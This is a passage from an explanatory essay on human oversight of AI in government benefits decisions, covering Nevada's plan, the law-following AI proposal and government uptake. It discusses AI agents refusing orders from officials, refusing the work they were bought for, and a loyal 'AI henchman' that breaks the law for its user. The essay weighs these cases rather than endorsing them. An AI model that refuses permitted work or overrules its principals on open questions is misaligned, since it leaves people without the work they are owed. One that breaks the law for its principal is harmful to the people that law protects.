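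The roles need different arrangements. A caseworker at the benefits agency needs time, medical knowledge and the original records to catch errors, and has to talk to the warehouse worker to treat them with dignity. Taking the blame requires only a signature, so it is the easiest role to create and the least useful to the worker.

A plan in Nevada shows how these aims can conflict. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the state's unemployment agency planned to have AI read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. The agency hoped to cut ruling time from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise the recommendation, and the agency would investigate any disagreement. If the referees are there to correct errors, the agency should also examine cases in which they agreed with the AI, because investigating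 only disagreements gives busy referees a reason to sign.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing legal duties on the AI agent itself. A law-following AI is loyal to the person it serves but refuses to break the law for them, whereas a loyal "AI henchman" breaks the law when doing so helps that person and the agent expects to get away with it. AI agents would have duties but no rights, so they would not become legal persons.

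O'Keefe and colleagues think AI systems can read statutes, reason about them and consult lawyers in hard cases, so programmers no longer need to translate a few legal rules into code, as earlier writers mostly imagined they would. They consider the most important laws to be the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as injuring people or damaging their property. They don't insist on perfect obedience to every law, and an agent might sometimes be allowed to take a legal risk.

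The case is strongest for government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits over unlawful acts. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone uses it in high-stakes government work. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) also calls for verification before agents receive government power.

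At the benefits agency, a law-following agent could restore part of the informal check that is lost when software replaces caseworkers who might have objected. If the director ordered it to end payments to people who plainly could not work, it would refuse and keep a record of who gave the order. The record matters because a refusal alone does not hold anyone to account.

Less obvious cases are harder. If the director decides that two hours of desk work a day counts as being able to work, lawyers may reasonably disagree about whether the statute allows it. An agent that refused would be overruling a public official on an open legal question. But if it always obeyed in doubtful cases, it would offer little protection against an official who worded unlawful orders carefully. The agent would do better to stop and refer the order to someone outside the director's control, such as an inspector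 general.

A strictly law-following agent might also refuse to do the job it was bought for. The benefits statute gives the decision to the director, and American law probably doesn't let the director delegate it to software without further authority. An agent that applied this limit would prepare the warehouse worker's file but refuse to end the payment.

Obeying existing law may not be enough, because legislatures wrote it for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that conduct can be harmless when people do it and harmful when AI systems do it much faster or on a much larger scale. One caseworker who asks a recipient for a new medical report within ten days causes little trouble. An AI agent that sent the same request to all 200,000 recipients on one morning could overwhelm their doctors and cause many recipients to miss the deadline. The paper also notes that legal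 concepts such as intent do not transfer easily to software.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal for law-following AI, traces the idea to ordinary agency law, under which human agents must obey the law whatever their principals want. The comparison is only partly apt, because the threat of punishment helps make human agents obey but has no such effect on software. Whether an AI agent obeys the law depends on how well its developer built and tested it. Scholars have not settled these questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which records discussions among more than forty participants, notes that any participant may disagree with many of the ideas in it.

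### How far governments have taken up these ideas

Many governments have endorsed human decisions in principle. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those whose AI ethics guidelines support having a human review important automated decisions and make the final call. Governments with such guidelines cover most of the world's population. But someone in the warehouse worker's position usually can't enforce a guideline, and some binding laws have given automated decisions more scope. Britain relaxed its restrictions on them in 2025, and Australia authorised computers to exercise discretion in its disability scheme in 2026.

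Record-keeping has advanced further. Caputo reports that American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 that they classed as high-impact. The White House budget office already has guidance on listing, assessing, monitoring and buying such systems. Caputo's proposal would turn much of this guidance into duties that courts could enforce. Of the laws and policies described here, Canada's directive, with its published assessments, is the closest to the dossier.

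Developers have adopted the idea of law-following AI more than legislatures have. O'Keefe and colleagues note that leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. But a company can change these instructions whenever it likes, so an agency that relied on them would want the commitment written into its contract.

On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's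 *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Burnham mainly warned about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a different problem from who decides a disability claim. A government could keep control of its AI agents, with the ability to correct them or switch them off, and still let them end payments without anyone reading the files.
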